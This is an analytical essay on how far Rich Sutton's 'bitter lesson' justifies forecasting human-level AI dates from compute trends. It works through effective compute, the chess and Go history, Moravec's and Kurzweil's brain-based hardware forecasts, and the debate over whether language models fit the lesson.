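# How far the bitter lesson licenses forecasting AI timelines from compute alone

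## What does the bitter lesson say, and what is a forecast from compute?

"The Bitter Lesson" is a March 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that, during seventy years of research into artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that make use of growing computing power had outperformed methods into which researchers built their own knowledge of the problem. He was giving advice on how to do research, but some forecasters have used the same idea to estimate when AI will match human abilities. If computing power drives progress and grows along a known trend, extending that trend might help predict the year this will happen.

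Forecasters cite the essay by name. In *GATE*, a model of how AI automation could change the economy, Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) quote Sutton to justify making computation their core input. They add that scaling laws have since supported his argument. These laws are simple formulas that predict a system's performance from its size and the amount of data it learns from. But forecasting a date also requires several quantities that Sutton does not estimate.

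### Sutton's essay

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) bases his argument on four observations about the history of AI. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying. In the long run, the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because the approach that succeeded is not the one researchers favored.

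Sutton's first example is chess. The machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, statistical methods that used a great deal of computation beat programs that encoded facts about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, early researchers designed programs to look for edges or cylinder-like shapes. Modern neural networks have little built in beyond convolution (applying the same small filter across the whole image) and learn the rest.

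The chess case is more complicated than Sutton suggests. Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as an outsider to the field, writes in his notes on the essay that Deep Blue, the 1997 machine, evaluated about 200 million positions per second at its peak, but it judged them using roughly 8,000 features, many of them taken from expert knowledge of chess. One feature concerned rooks standing behind certain pawns, and Deep Blue's builders considered it critical in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen calls the machine a hybrid. He also accepts that purer methods won later, citing DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess from the rules alone. Chess therefore supports Sutton's claim about which methods win in the long run, but it doesn't show that expert knowledge was useless in 1997, as Sutton concedes in his second observation.

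Sutton ultimately attributes the repeated pattern to the falling cost of computation, which he links to Moore's law, or more generally to the exponential fall in the price of each unit of calculation. If computers never got faster, adding knowledge would be almost the only way to do better. Sutton thinks researchers tend to work as if this were the case, yet over a period only slightly longer than a typical project they get massively more computation. Methods that can use the extra computation improve without anyone adding a new idea, while a hand-written rule about rooks does not. Writing rules also takes time away from work on methods that scale, and the rules tend to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale later.

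Sutton singles out search and learning because they seem to keep improving however much computation becomes available. A search program works through possible actions and their consequences and picks the best, and more computation lets it look further ahead. A learning program adjusts its internal numbers to fit examples or experience, and more computation lets it adjust more of them on more data. Sutton's second argument for these methods does not depend on the price of computation. He holds that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so nobody will ever finish writing them down, and researchers should build in only the methods by which a system can discover such things for itself.

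Sutton contrasts algorithms that benefit from more computation with algorithms that do not. His claim that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation" is easily misread as saying that only compute matters. But leveraging computation takes algorithms, such as search and learning, and people had to invent good versions of them.

### The quantities in a forecast

The basic unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as one addition or one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that developers use to train a model. Hardware speed is a rate, in FLOP per second. *Transformative AI and Compute* notes that people use the word "compute" for both the quantity and the rate. Even specialists confuse the two. Erdil and colleagues define FLOP in a footnote as operations per second and then use it for totals.

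Erdil and colleagues use the example of Nvidia's H100, which costs about $30,000 and performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. At that speed, 10,000 H100s would take about twelve days to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. In practice they would take longer, because chips rarely reach their full rated speed.

The amount of compute in a training run depends on how much calculation a dollar buys (the price-performance of hardware) and how many dollars the developer spends. Sutton's argument is about price-performance, but most of the recent growth in training compute has come from spending. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, while the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown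 1.49-fold a year since 2023. These last two rates multiply to a little over five, which is consistent with the growth in compute, although the figures cover different periods. Measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth.

Chips also don't get cheaper at a steady rate. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the improvement in price-performance was 36% to 66% a year. It found that price-performance hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

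Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute later designs needed to match the image-recognition accuracy that a famous network called AlexNet reached in 2012. By 2019, matching it took 44 times less compute. The term "algorithmic progress" is a little misleading, since many estimates also count gains from better training data, so Epoch AI proposes "software progress" instead in a 2026 newsletter essay.

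Effective compute combines hardware, spending and algorithms in one measure. It is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain of current algorithms over those of a reference year. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, using algorithms three times as efficient as last year's. The model has 3 × 10^25 effective FLOP by last year's standard, because the developer would have needed that many real operations to get the same result with last year's algorithms. Hernandez and Brown estimated that between 2012 and 2018 the compute in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 300,000 and algorithms became 25 times as efficient, so effective compute grew by a factor of 7.5 million. They called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest.

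Effective compute is a convenient unit, but its value depends on how performance is measured. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives test loss (a model's prediction error on data it has not seen) as an example of a measure, and a different one could give a different figure. Erdil and colleagues concede that a single innovation might reduce the compute needed by a factor of two in a tiny model and a factor of ten in an enormous one. They also concede that some techniques reduce the compute needed for existing abilities without bringing new ones any closer. Counting those techniques can overstate progress toward an ability that no system has yet, which is what a forecaster wants to predict. Estimates of efficiency gains can also be too low. Hernandez and Brown thought that the largest gains probably come when a capability first appears, and their method cannot measure those gains because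 no earlier system had reached the same performance.

The unit also leaves out the compute a finished model uses when it runs. Letting a model work longer on a problem can make up for a smaller training run. Erdil and colleagues estimate that one to two orders of magnitude more running compute can replace about one order of magnitude of training compute, but only within limits.

The last ingredient is the compute threshold, the amount of effective compute that a forecaster assumes is enough to train the system. No one can observe this threshold, so forecasters have to estimate it indirectly. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, inferred his from the processing power of the brain. The later "biological anchors" approach uses several comparisons with living things, and other forecasters extrapolate scaling laws.

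### What the date is a date of

A threshold has to be set for a particular target system, and forecasters choose different targets. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI whose wide deployment would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, and puts the chance of one by 2035 above 50%. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use "transformative AGI" for AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less.

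The forecasts of more than 50% by 2035 and less than 1% by 2043 do not quite contradict each other, because they define success differently. A system that outdid people at almost every cognitive task but cost ten times a human wage would meet the first definition and fail the second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say explicitly that their bar is much higher than expensive superhuman AGI. Some of the gap is surely real disagreement, but we can't tell how much from the two figures alone. The second definition also depends on how much the trained system costs to run, which a threshold on training compute does not cover.

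Sutton has his own definition of human-level AI. *Creating Human-level AI*, the slides for a talk he gave in January 2015, describes the goal as understanding the principles of intelligence well enough to design beings as intelligent as ourselves. Read strictly, this would exclude a system that matched people at everything if nobody understood how it worked, though other forecasters would count such a system. Sutton gave a 25% chance of reaching his goal by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040, and a 10% chance of never reaching it. He also showed a chart by Moravec of computing power per $1,000 doubling every 18 months, but he offered the odds as an educated guess and did not calculate them from the chart. About a decade later, after Sutton had won the 2024 Turing Award, BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”* reported the same odds for 2030 and 2040.

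### From growth rates to a year

With a target and a threshold in hand, the rest is arithmetic. Effective compute is a product:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

In the Direct Approach model, Epoch AI counts transformative AI as achievable in the first year in which this product exceeds the threshold. If each factor grows by a steady percentage, the product does too, and on a scale of orders of magnitude the yearly gains simply add up. That gives the general form of the forecast:

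years to arrival = orders of magnitude still missing ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

A compute-only forecast calculates the date from hardware and spending trends and a threshold. It either leaves out algorithmic progress or includes it at a fixed rate. For example, a forecast could start from a model with 10^25 effective FLOP, with price-performance and spending growing at the rates on Epoch AI's dashboard and algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year. The starting point, the algorithmic rate and the two thresholds below are invented.

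| What keeps growing | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to a threshold of 10^30 | Years to a threshold of 10^35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance, spending and algorithms | 1.19 | 4 | 8 |
| Price-performance and spending | 0.72 | 7 | 14 |
| Price-performance and algorithms | 0.65 | 8 | 15 |
| Price-performance only | 0.17 | 29 | 58 |

A 100,000-fold error in the threshold shifts the forecast by about four years when everything grows at once, but by 29 years when the only change is cheaper chips. Fast growth therefore makes the forecast less sensitive to the threshold, but only while that growth lasts, as the formula assumes it will. Seven years of spending growth at 3.5-fold a year would turn a $100 million training run into one costing more than $600 billion.

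A forecast from compute uses five numbers: the threshold, the effective compute of today's systems, and the growth rates of price-performance, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Sutton's essay bears most directly on the growth of price-performance, which on its own gives the slowest row in the table. How far the essay justifies a forecast date depends on whether it supports any of the other four numbers.

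## Does the bitter lesson imply a date?

A forecaster who wants to get from Sutton's essay to a year has to supply several missing steps. Written out in full, the inference has five premises:

1. General methods that use growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge.
2. Such methods, whether researchers have them now or find them in time, are enough to produce the target system.
3. Forecasters know the compute threshold for that system within useful bounds.
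4. Compute keeps growing at a rate that forecasters can predict.
5. Algorithmic progress is either negligible or worth a steady amount of extra compute each year.

General methods will reach the target in a predictable year if they are sufficient, forecasters know the threshold, and compute and algorithms both improve at steady rates. These four premises give the date without Sutton's main claim, that general methods beat hand-built ones. His claim only makes it unlikely that someone will get there earlier by writing human knowledge into a program.

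### What the essay supports

Sutton argues that general methods win, using cases from games, speech and vision. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he went further and said that learning and search had won the old argument completely. But this claim is about which approach wins, and it has no timescale. Nielsen asks whether "ultimately" means in 5 years, 20 or 100. He admits he has no evidence, but guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997.

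Sutton assumes that compute will keep growing, but he gives no rate for the fall in the price of computation and no reason to expect it to continue. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, OpenAI's analysis of large training runs, attributed the growth in compute mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them, rather than to falling prices. Growth could therefore slow if budgets stop rising, even if prices keep falling.

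Sutton comes closest to claiming that general methods are enough when he writes that search and learning "seem to scale arbitrarily". But a method can keep improving with more computation and still need more than anyone will ever have to reach a given target. In his account, past breakthroughs came when massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Falling prices make the computation available, but somebody still has to find the means, and Sutton doesn't estimate how long that takes.

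Sutton does not discuss the size of the compute threshold or the speed of algorithmic progress in the essay. He didn't need to, because he was advising researchers. A researcher choosing between hand-written rules and a learning program only has to know that computers will be much faster soon after the project ends.

### From chess to Go

Sutton writes that the board game Go followed the same pattern as chess about 20 years later. Researchers first used human knowledge to avoid search, he says, and their efforts proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search effectively at scale. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Computers became much faster between the two wins, so Go looks like a promising case for predicting the date of a breakthrough from hardware.

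The method that worked for chess did not work for Go. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, gave two reasons. A chess player has about 40 possible moves at each turn and a Go player can have more than 250, so the number of sequences to search grows much faster. They thought evaluating positions was the bigger problem. A chess program can judge a position fairly well by adding up the value of the pieces and their locations. In Go, the value of a stone depends on all the others and on which groups will survive a long fight, and nobody knew how to write that judgment into a program. Searching further ahead is of little use if the program can't evaluate the positions it reaches.

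Around 2005, researchers developed Monte Carlo tree search, which gets around the missing judgment. The program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, records who won, and repeats this many times. The share of random games won from a position estimates its value. The program then runs more simulations on the moves that have done well, while still trying some it has hardly explored. In its simplest form, the method needs only the rules of the game, and it can use however much computation is available.

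Go programs improved greatly. In 2009 Fuego, developed by Schaeffer and colleagues, beat the professional Chou Chun-hsun without a handicap on a small 9-by-9 board. By 2014 Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional on the full board with a head start of four stones, which put it at the level of a very strong amateur. But Schaeffer and colleagues reported that progress had slowed in the preceding few years.

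AlphaGo added "policy networks" to select moves and "value networks" to evaluate positions, as DeepMind's paper *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) describes. The networks learned from games between human experts and then from games the program played against itself. Even without looking ahead, they played about as well as the best Monte Carlo programs.

Learned evaluation was an old idea by then. Gerald Tesauro had used it in the early 1990s in TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned from its own games. Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo was in some sense "merely a scaling up" of TD-Gammon, though he added that the scaling was considerable and the search included a further innovation. Learned evaluation, one ingredient of AlphaGo, therefore existed in 1997, but Go programmers had not yet adopted another, Monte Carlo search. A forecaster could not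 have predicted from trends in chip prices that they would adopt it around 2005.

### How much of AlphaGo was hardware?

Still, much of AlphaGo's lead over its rivals came from the size of the machine it ran on. On the eve of the match against Lee, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), reviewed DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo on machines of different sizes. The smallest version used 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and one graphics processor (GPU), and was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and another leading program, Zen. The largest used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. From the smallest version to the largest, AlphaGo's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional level.

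Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, estimate that ten times more computing power adds about 246 Elo points in Go. They also calculate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee as Deep Blue used against Kasparov. At their rate, that difference would add about 950 points. It's hard to separate the effects of hardware and ideas in such estimates, because newer programs tend to have both more computing power and better algorithms. For chess, Thompson and colleagues get a nearly identical 242 points from programs built between 1957 and 2019. But they also cite a study which found that a modern chess algorithm would have reached Kasparov's level on a single 100 MHz machine from 1994, years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power.

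Brundage's comparison is also incomplete. He knew of no test of Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's, so he couldn't tell how much stronger AlphaGo's algorithms were on equal hardware. Still, he concluded that the same algorithms would probably not have produced a superhuman Go program 10 or 20 years earlier. Fast hardware was therefore probably necessary in Go, but with faster hardware alone, programmers would still have had a search method that could not judge positions.

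### A hardware-only forecast made in 1997

In 1997, someone forecasting progress in Go from hardware alone could easily have started with Deep Blue's 200 million chess positions per second and assumed a doubling every 18 months, the rate on the Moravec chart that Sutton later showed. It would have been harder to set the threshold, the amount of computing power Go would require.

One natural choice is the speed at which a Go program could look as far ahead as a chess program in the same time. Go has 250 options per turn and chess has 40, so each extra move of lookahead multiplies the computation Go needs relative to chess by 6.25. A Go program would need about 60,000 times Deep Blue's speed to match chess over six moves (three by each side), and 3.6 billion times to match it over twelve.

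Another threshold comes from Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's builders, who wrote about Go in 2007. The Slashdot user prostoalex, in *Cracking Go*, quotes his "gut feeling" that a machine searching a trillion positions per second would be enough to play at the highest level. That is 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed. The last row of the table uses Thompson and colleagues' estimate for AlphaGo. The years are calculated from 1997, assuming that a Go position takes no more work to examine than a chess position.

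| Threshold for Go | Multiple of Deep Blue | Forecast year |
|---|---|---|
| Match chess lookahead over 6 moves | 60,000 | 2021 |
| Match chess lookahead over 12 moves | 3.6 billion | 2045 |
| Hsu's trillion positions per second | 5,000 | 2015 |
| AlphaGo's hardware, known afterwards | 7,500 | 2016 |

The two forecasts that someone could have made in 1997 miss by about 5 and 29 years, and each extra move of lookahead makes the predicted date another four years later. The accurate forecasts rely on later information. Hsu chose his threshold ten years after Deep Blue's victory. He correctly expected a champion-level machine within a decade, but wrongly expected it to win by the same brute-force search as Deep Blue. Google wrote in *AlphaGo* (2016), a blog post about the program, that traditional brute-force methods "don't have a chance in Go".

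Even the last row contains two errors that roughly cancel. At a doubling every 18 months, computing power per dollar would have grown about 6,500-fold between the two matches. According to Thompson and colleagues, individual chips had improved only about 100-fold, and AlphaGo made up the difference by using about 75 times as many of them. (Price per calculation and speed per chip are different measures, so the comparison is rough.) If the number of chips had stayed the same and they had kept improving at that slower rate, a machine as powerful as AlphaGo's would have arrived in about 2036. The count also leaves out the computation DeepMind used to train the networks beforehand.

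Forecasters who extrapolated the playing strength of Go programs also disagreed with each other. Brundage reports that Hiroshi Yamashita projected the trend in 2011 and expected superhuman Go in four years, one year too early. A chart in Sutton's slides from January 2015 showed steady improvement since the arrival of Monte Carlo search and projected a computer world champion in 2025, but AlphaGo beat Lee 14 months after that talk. Brundage thought effort was part of the explanation, because small teams with modest hardware had produced the earlier trend, whereas DeepMind put 15 to 20 people and a huge cluster on the problem.

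### Sutton's own forecast

Sutton's odds for human-level AI, 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, come from the same slides as the Go chart. He gave the talk four years before the essay, but he already had the argument. On a slide titled "We have seen this story before", he contrasted the human ideas that researchers had thought were key in chess, Go, language and vision with the large-scale search or learning that turned out to be key in each.

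The 10% that Sutton gave for "never" seems unrelated to hardware. Earlier in the talk he said there was about a 90% chance that AI will eventually happen, if it is possible at all, and the exception he named was that humanity might destroy itself first. He also said that his plan for building AI required solving "a key technical problem", which was finding an efficient way for a system to learn continuously from its own stream of experience. He thought that once this was solved, researchers "may have" all the general principles they need. His odds therefore cover uncertainty about ideas as well as about the price of computers.

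When Sutton repeated the odds for 2030 and 2040 to BetaKit in March 2025, the article linked them to the falling price of computing power. Giving the same odds ten years later made the forecast slightly bolder, because some of the original 25% must have covered the years before 2025. If that share was 10 percentage points, for example, then by 2025 the original forecast implied only a 17% chance by 2030 and 44% by 2040. To say 25% and 50% again, he had to think the remaining years more promising than he had in 2015, unless he was just repeating the old figures without updating them.

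### Do language models follow the lesson?

Modern forecasts from compute mostly count the computation that goes into large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing. In the 2025 interview, Patel told Sutton that people use his essay to justify making these models bigger. Sutton replied that it was an open question whether they are a case of the bitter lesson, because they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects them to run out of human data and lose to systems that learn from experience, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

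Sutton's deeper objection is about what the models learn. A language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, whereas an animal or a reinforcement-learning system acts, sees what happens and adjusts. He holds that without a goal in the world there is no right or wrong thing to do, and he doesn't accept predicting text as a goal because the prediction doesn't influence the text. The models also don't keep learning while in use.

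In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast conversation, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they allowed enormous scaling but the internet is finite and the world is far bigger than what people have written down. He thinks it is a mistake to make up the shortfall with synthetic data (training examples that a program generates), since any simulated world is tiny next to the real one. He called the models an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language, and put language at "20 percent or a quarter" of intelligence. Javed, his former student, said the obstacle to continual learning is "absolutely an algorithmic gap". If a developer keeps updating a network on one new example after another, the network loses what it learned earlier. Sutton believes the right algorithm can fix this. The two men have founded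 a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems, so they have a stake in being right.

Patel replies that language models are the only scalable way anyone has found to use huge amounts of computation to learn about the world. He agrees that future systems will need to learn from experience, and thinks that most of the computation will eventually go into that learning. But he sees no reason they can't start from a language model. Imitating people gives a model reasonable first attempts, some of which succeed, and developers can then train it on those. Patel pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after such training. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to standard planning, because a system doesn't have to discover the rules by experience. He said that starting from human knowledge isn't bad in principle but had always turned out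 badly in practice, and he speculated that people get locked into that approach.

The disagreement partly depends on what "human knowledge" means. In Sutton's essay it mostly means what researchers build into a program by hand. He counts speech recognition with "huge training sets" as a victory for general methods, although people produced the speech. By that standard, language models are a victory too, since nobody writes the rules of grammar into them. Sutton's best precedent for his stricter standard is AlphaZero, which learned without the human games that AlphaGo had used and became the stronger player. But a Go program can play itself millions of times because the rules specify exactly what each move does, so AlphaZero is weak evidence about areas where experience is slow and expensive to gather. Sutton conceded in the Sequoia Capital conversation that researchers have yet to show a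 system that learns how its world works and uses that knowledge to plan.

For a forecaster, the dispute is over whether existing general methods are enough. If Sutton is right, language models will never reach the threshold that the forecaster measures their compute against, and the date depends on when somebody works out continual learning. If Patel is right, that compute does count as progress toward the threshold, though an unknown amount of new work may still be needed.

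### Advice or a clock

The essay has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, it advises backing methods that will improve as computation gets cheaper. Sutton's 2026 summary for Sequoia Capital fits this reading. He told researchers not to be distracted by human knowledge, but added that they do need "fancy algorithms", so long as these scale with computation. Nielsen likewise treats the lesson as a heuristic and thinks that it doesn't hold in all circumstances. On the strong reading, we can infer from the price of computation how close human-level AI is. This requires all five premises, while the weak reading requires only that general methods are superior and that prices continue to fall somewhat.

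The weak reading still has some use in forecasting. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat humans at Go. He was right that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months of practice. Sutton's lesson is a reason to distrust such forecasts, because they judge the future by methods that don't improve with computation. After AlphaGo's victory, Hut told a journalist that he had been "way off", the Deccan Herald reported. But someone who knew in 1997 that a hundred years was too long could not have concluded from that alone that it would take 19.

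When Patel asked whether the bitter lesson would still hold once AI systems do the research, Sutton called it an observation about seventy years of history that need not apply to the next seventy. He does use Moore's law to estimate when a system could run on less power. Oak Lab wants to build a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, and in the Sequoia Capital conversation he reasoned that, with a doubling every 18 months, a system that needs 2,000 watts today would need only 20 in ten years. That calculation assumes the system already works. Javed thought the goal achievable in five to ten years "with the right algorithms", but neither he nor Sutton used the price of computation to predict when those algorithms would be found.

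## What happened to forecasts made from hardware alone?

Hans Moravec used the price of computation to predict when machines would match people. He estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, then extended the trend in computer prices until a machine that fast became affordable. He could therefore predict a date without specifying which algorithms the machine would run.

### Moravec's calculation

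In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec described how his estimates had changed. In the early 1970s his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, held that existing computers were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec doubted this because his laboratory's mainframe couldn't even process stereo vision in real time. By comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits, he estimated that matching the brain would take about 10^12 operations per second, a million times the speed of the computers AI researchers had. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could close the gap in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he still thought ten years was possible, but nobody funded such a project.

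For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec started again from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it well, and he had long experience of writing robot-vision programs that did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave the later version of the calculation:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in the image, ten times a second.
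2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes 10^14 instructions per second.
4. At the rate prices were falling, home computers would reach that speed before 2030.

The 1988 version used the same figure for the retina but scaled it up by the number of neurons, giving 10^13 operations per second for the brain. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a set of exchanges with Robin Hanson and other critics, he argued that evolution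 can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones, so it should maximize computation per unit of volume. The change raised the threshold tenfold, but the date for a $1,000 machine stayed at about 2030 because the price of computing had fallen faster in the 1990s than he had expected.

Moravec tested the new threshold against chess. He multiplied Deep Blue's 200 million positions per second by the roughly 16,000 instructions an ordinary computer needs for each, which gave 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with 1/30 efficiency, and he took the close chess match as support for his estimate. But he had no separate measure of Kasparov's efficiency. If his estimate for the brain had been ten times higher, he could have assumed 1/300 efficiency, and the match would have supported that estimate equally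 well.

It's harder to say when Moravec expected human-level AI itself. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives his 1988 prediction as AGI in 2010, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has used that date as a warning against such forecasts. In his 1988 book, though, Moravec gave 2010 as the date for a supercomputer with enough speed, and he also wrote of "human equivalence in 40 years", which would be 2028. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he expected robots that reason like people between 2030 and 2040. He told a critic in 1998 that he was working "towards AI around 2020", then gave 2040 in *Rise of the Robots* (1999). The 2010 date therefore looks like a hardware forecast that others have read as a forecast of AI.

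### Kurzweil and Legg

Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, they based their predictions on the brain's operations per second. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used similar comparisons to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century, though he also discussed ways of creating the software.

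Kurzweil's threshold was much higher than Moravec's. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he estimated that the brain's hundred trillion connections, all computing at once at 200 calculations per second each, perform 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in about twenty years. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, uses 10^16 and gives the year as about 2023.

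Kurzweil also expected prices to fall faster. He wrote in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* that the computing speed a dollar could buy had once doubled every three years, then every two, and was by then doubling every year, and he expected the acceleration to continue. In the appendix, the price of one brain's worth of computing falls from $1,000 in 2023 to one cent in 2037, which means computing per dollar doubles about every ten months. With growth that fast, errors in the brain estimate hardly matter. Kurzweil argued in 2000 that an error of a factor of a thousand would move his date by only nine years. At the 49% annual growth on Epoch AI's dashboard, the same error would move it by 17 years.

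Legg has hardly changed his forecast. At the end of 2011 he kept a distribution with a mean of 2028 and a peak in 2025. More recently, The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reported that he gives even odds that by 2028 an agent will be able to handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which would also be able to do things like develop new scientific theories, three to six years after that.

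### Did the hardware arrive on time?

Supercomputers reached Moravec's 1988 threshold of 10^13 operations per second earlier than he had forecast. He reported that several had passed it by the early 2000s. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, and the cluster measured faster than the threshold. Moravec had forecast that a $10 million machine would reach it by 2010.

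For more recent prices, Erdil and colleagues' 2025 figures for Nvidia's H100 chip give a rough check. At $30,000 for 10^15 FLOP per second, each threshold corresponds to a certain value of H100s:

| Forecast | Operations per second | Forecast for a $1,000 machine | Cost at the H100's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | 2030 | $300 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | before 2030 | $3,000 |
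| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | about 2023 | $300,000 |

Moravec's first forecast came true early, and with growth of 49% a year the second would come true in about 2028. Kurzweil's was wrong by a factor of 300, which would take another 14 years to make up at that rate. The comparison makes all three forecasts look more accurate than they were, because it counts a fraction of an H100, which nobody can buy, and leaves out the computer the chip needs. MIPS and FLOP are also different units, and Anders Sandberg, another of the 1998 commentators, warned that MIPS figures depend heavily on the benchmark and the type of processor. Correcting for these problems would not close Kurzweil's 300-fold gap.

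Moravec did better partly because his forecast of "before 2030" allowed for a considerable slowdown in hardware progress, whereas Kurzweil's date required the pace to increase. In 1999 Moravec noted that a $1,600 laptop achieved 500 MIPS. Computing power per dollar had to double about 18 more times before a $1,000 machine would have the power of a brain. If it had kept doubling every year, as he said it had in the 1990s, such a machine would have arrived in about 2017. With a doubling every 18 months it would arrive in 2026, and with one every two years in about 2036.

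Moravec was wrong about spending. He based his forecast on $1,000 machines because he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. He reasoned that nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to imitate one person. David Villa, a commentator, replied that proving it could be done might be worth the money, and that slightly more money might buy a machine capable of improving itself. Moravec answered that too few people believed it would pay off, and that spending more brought "merely linear increases" in power while waiting brought exponential ones. But developers did not wait for the $1,000 machine, and their spending on training has grown exponentially since 2020.

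### The cost of running a mind and the cost of training one

All these thresholds are estimates of how many operations per second a finished mind needs while thinking. But a computer can be fast enough to run a program that nobody knows how to produce. In modern AI, training produces the program, and this takes computation separate from that needed to run it.

Moravec expected factories to train robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer inside each robot, then copy the results into all of them. But he did not account for this training when he forecast a date.

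Moravec's own numbers barely constrain how much computation training might take. A brain that performs 10^14 operations per second performs about 6 × 10^22 in its first twenty years, which two H100s could match in a year at full speed. A program that learned as efficiently as a child would therefore take little computation to train. But a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Moravec told his critics that evolution had needed at most 10^18 "survival experiments" to produce intelligence. If each of these was the month-long life of a housefly, which he rated at 100 MIPS, the total would be about 3 × 10^32 operations. The two totals differ by nearly ten orders of magnitude, although both are consistent with the same speed for the finished mind. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors later used training compute as its threshold for this reason.

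Moravec assumed that engineers would find the software by trial and error while the hardware improved. In a simple model he sketched for Hanson, 1,000 researchers start with computers of 100 MIPS, the machines double in power every year, and AI arrives in year 20, when a single machine reaches the power of a brain. Ten researchers, each with a $10 million machine, would have enough power by year 14, but Moravec didn't think so few people could try enough ideas. Hanson pointed out that the model lacked the number of trials needed, the cost of each, and how the rate of successful trials depends on researchers and machines. Without those quantities, the arrival of AI in year 20 is an assumption of the model.

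### Was hardware the obstacle?

This record can be read as showing that hardware alone was never enough for human-level AI. Supercomputers passed Moravec's 1988 threshold by 2004, and 22 years later there is still no general agreement that any system has reached human level. Moravec could reply that those early supercomputers were not available for AI work, but AI developers now buy H100s by the thousand, and each one is ten times as fast as his 1998 estimate for the human brain.

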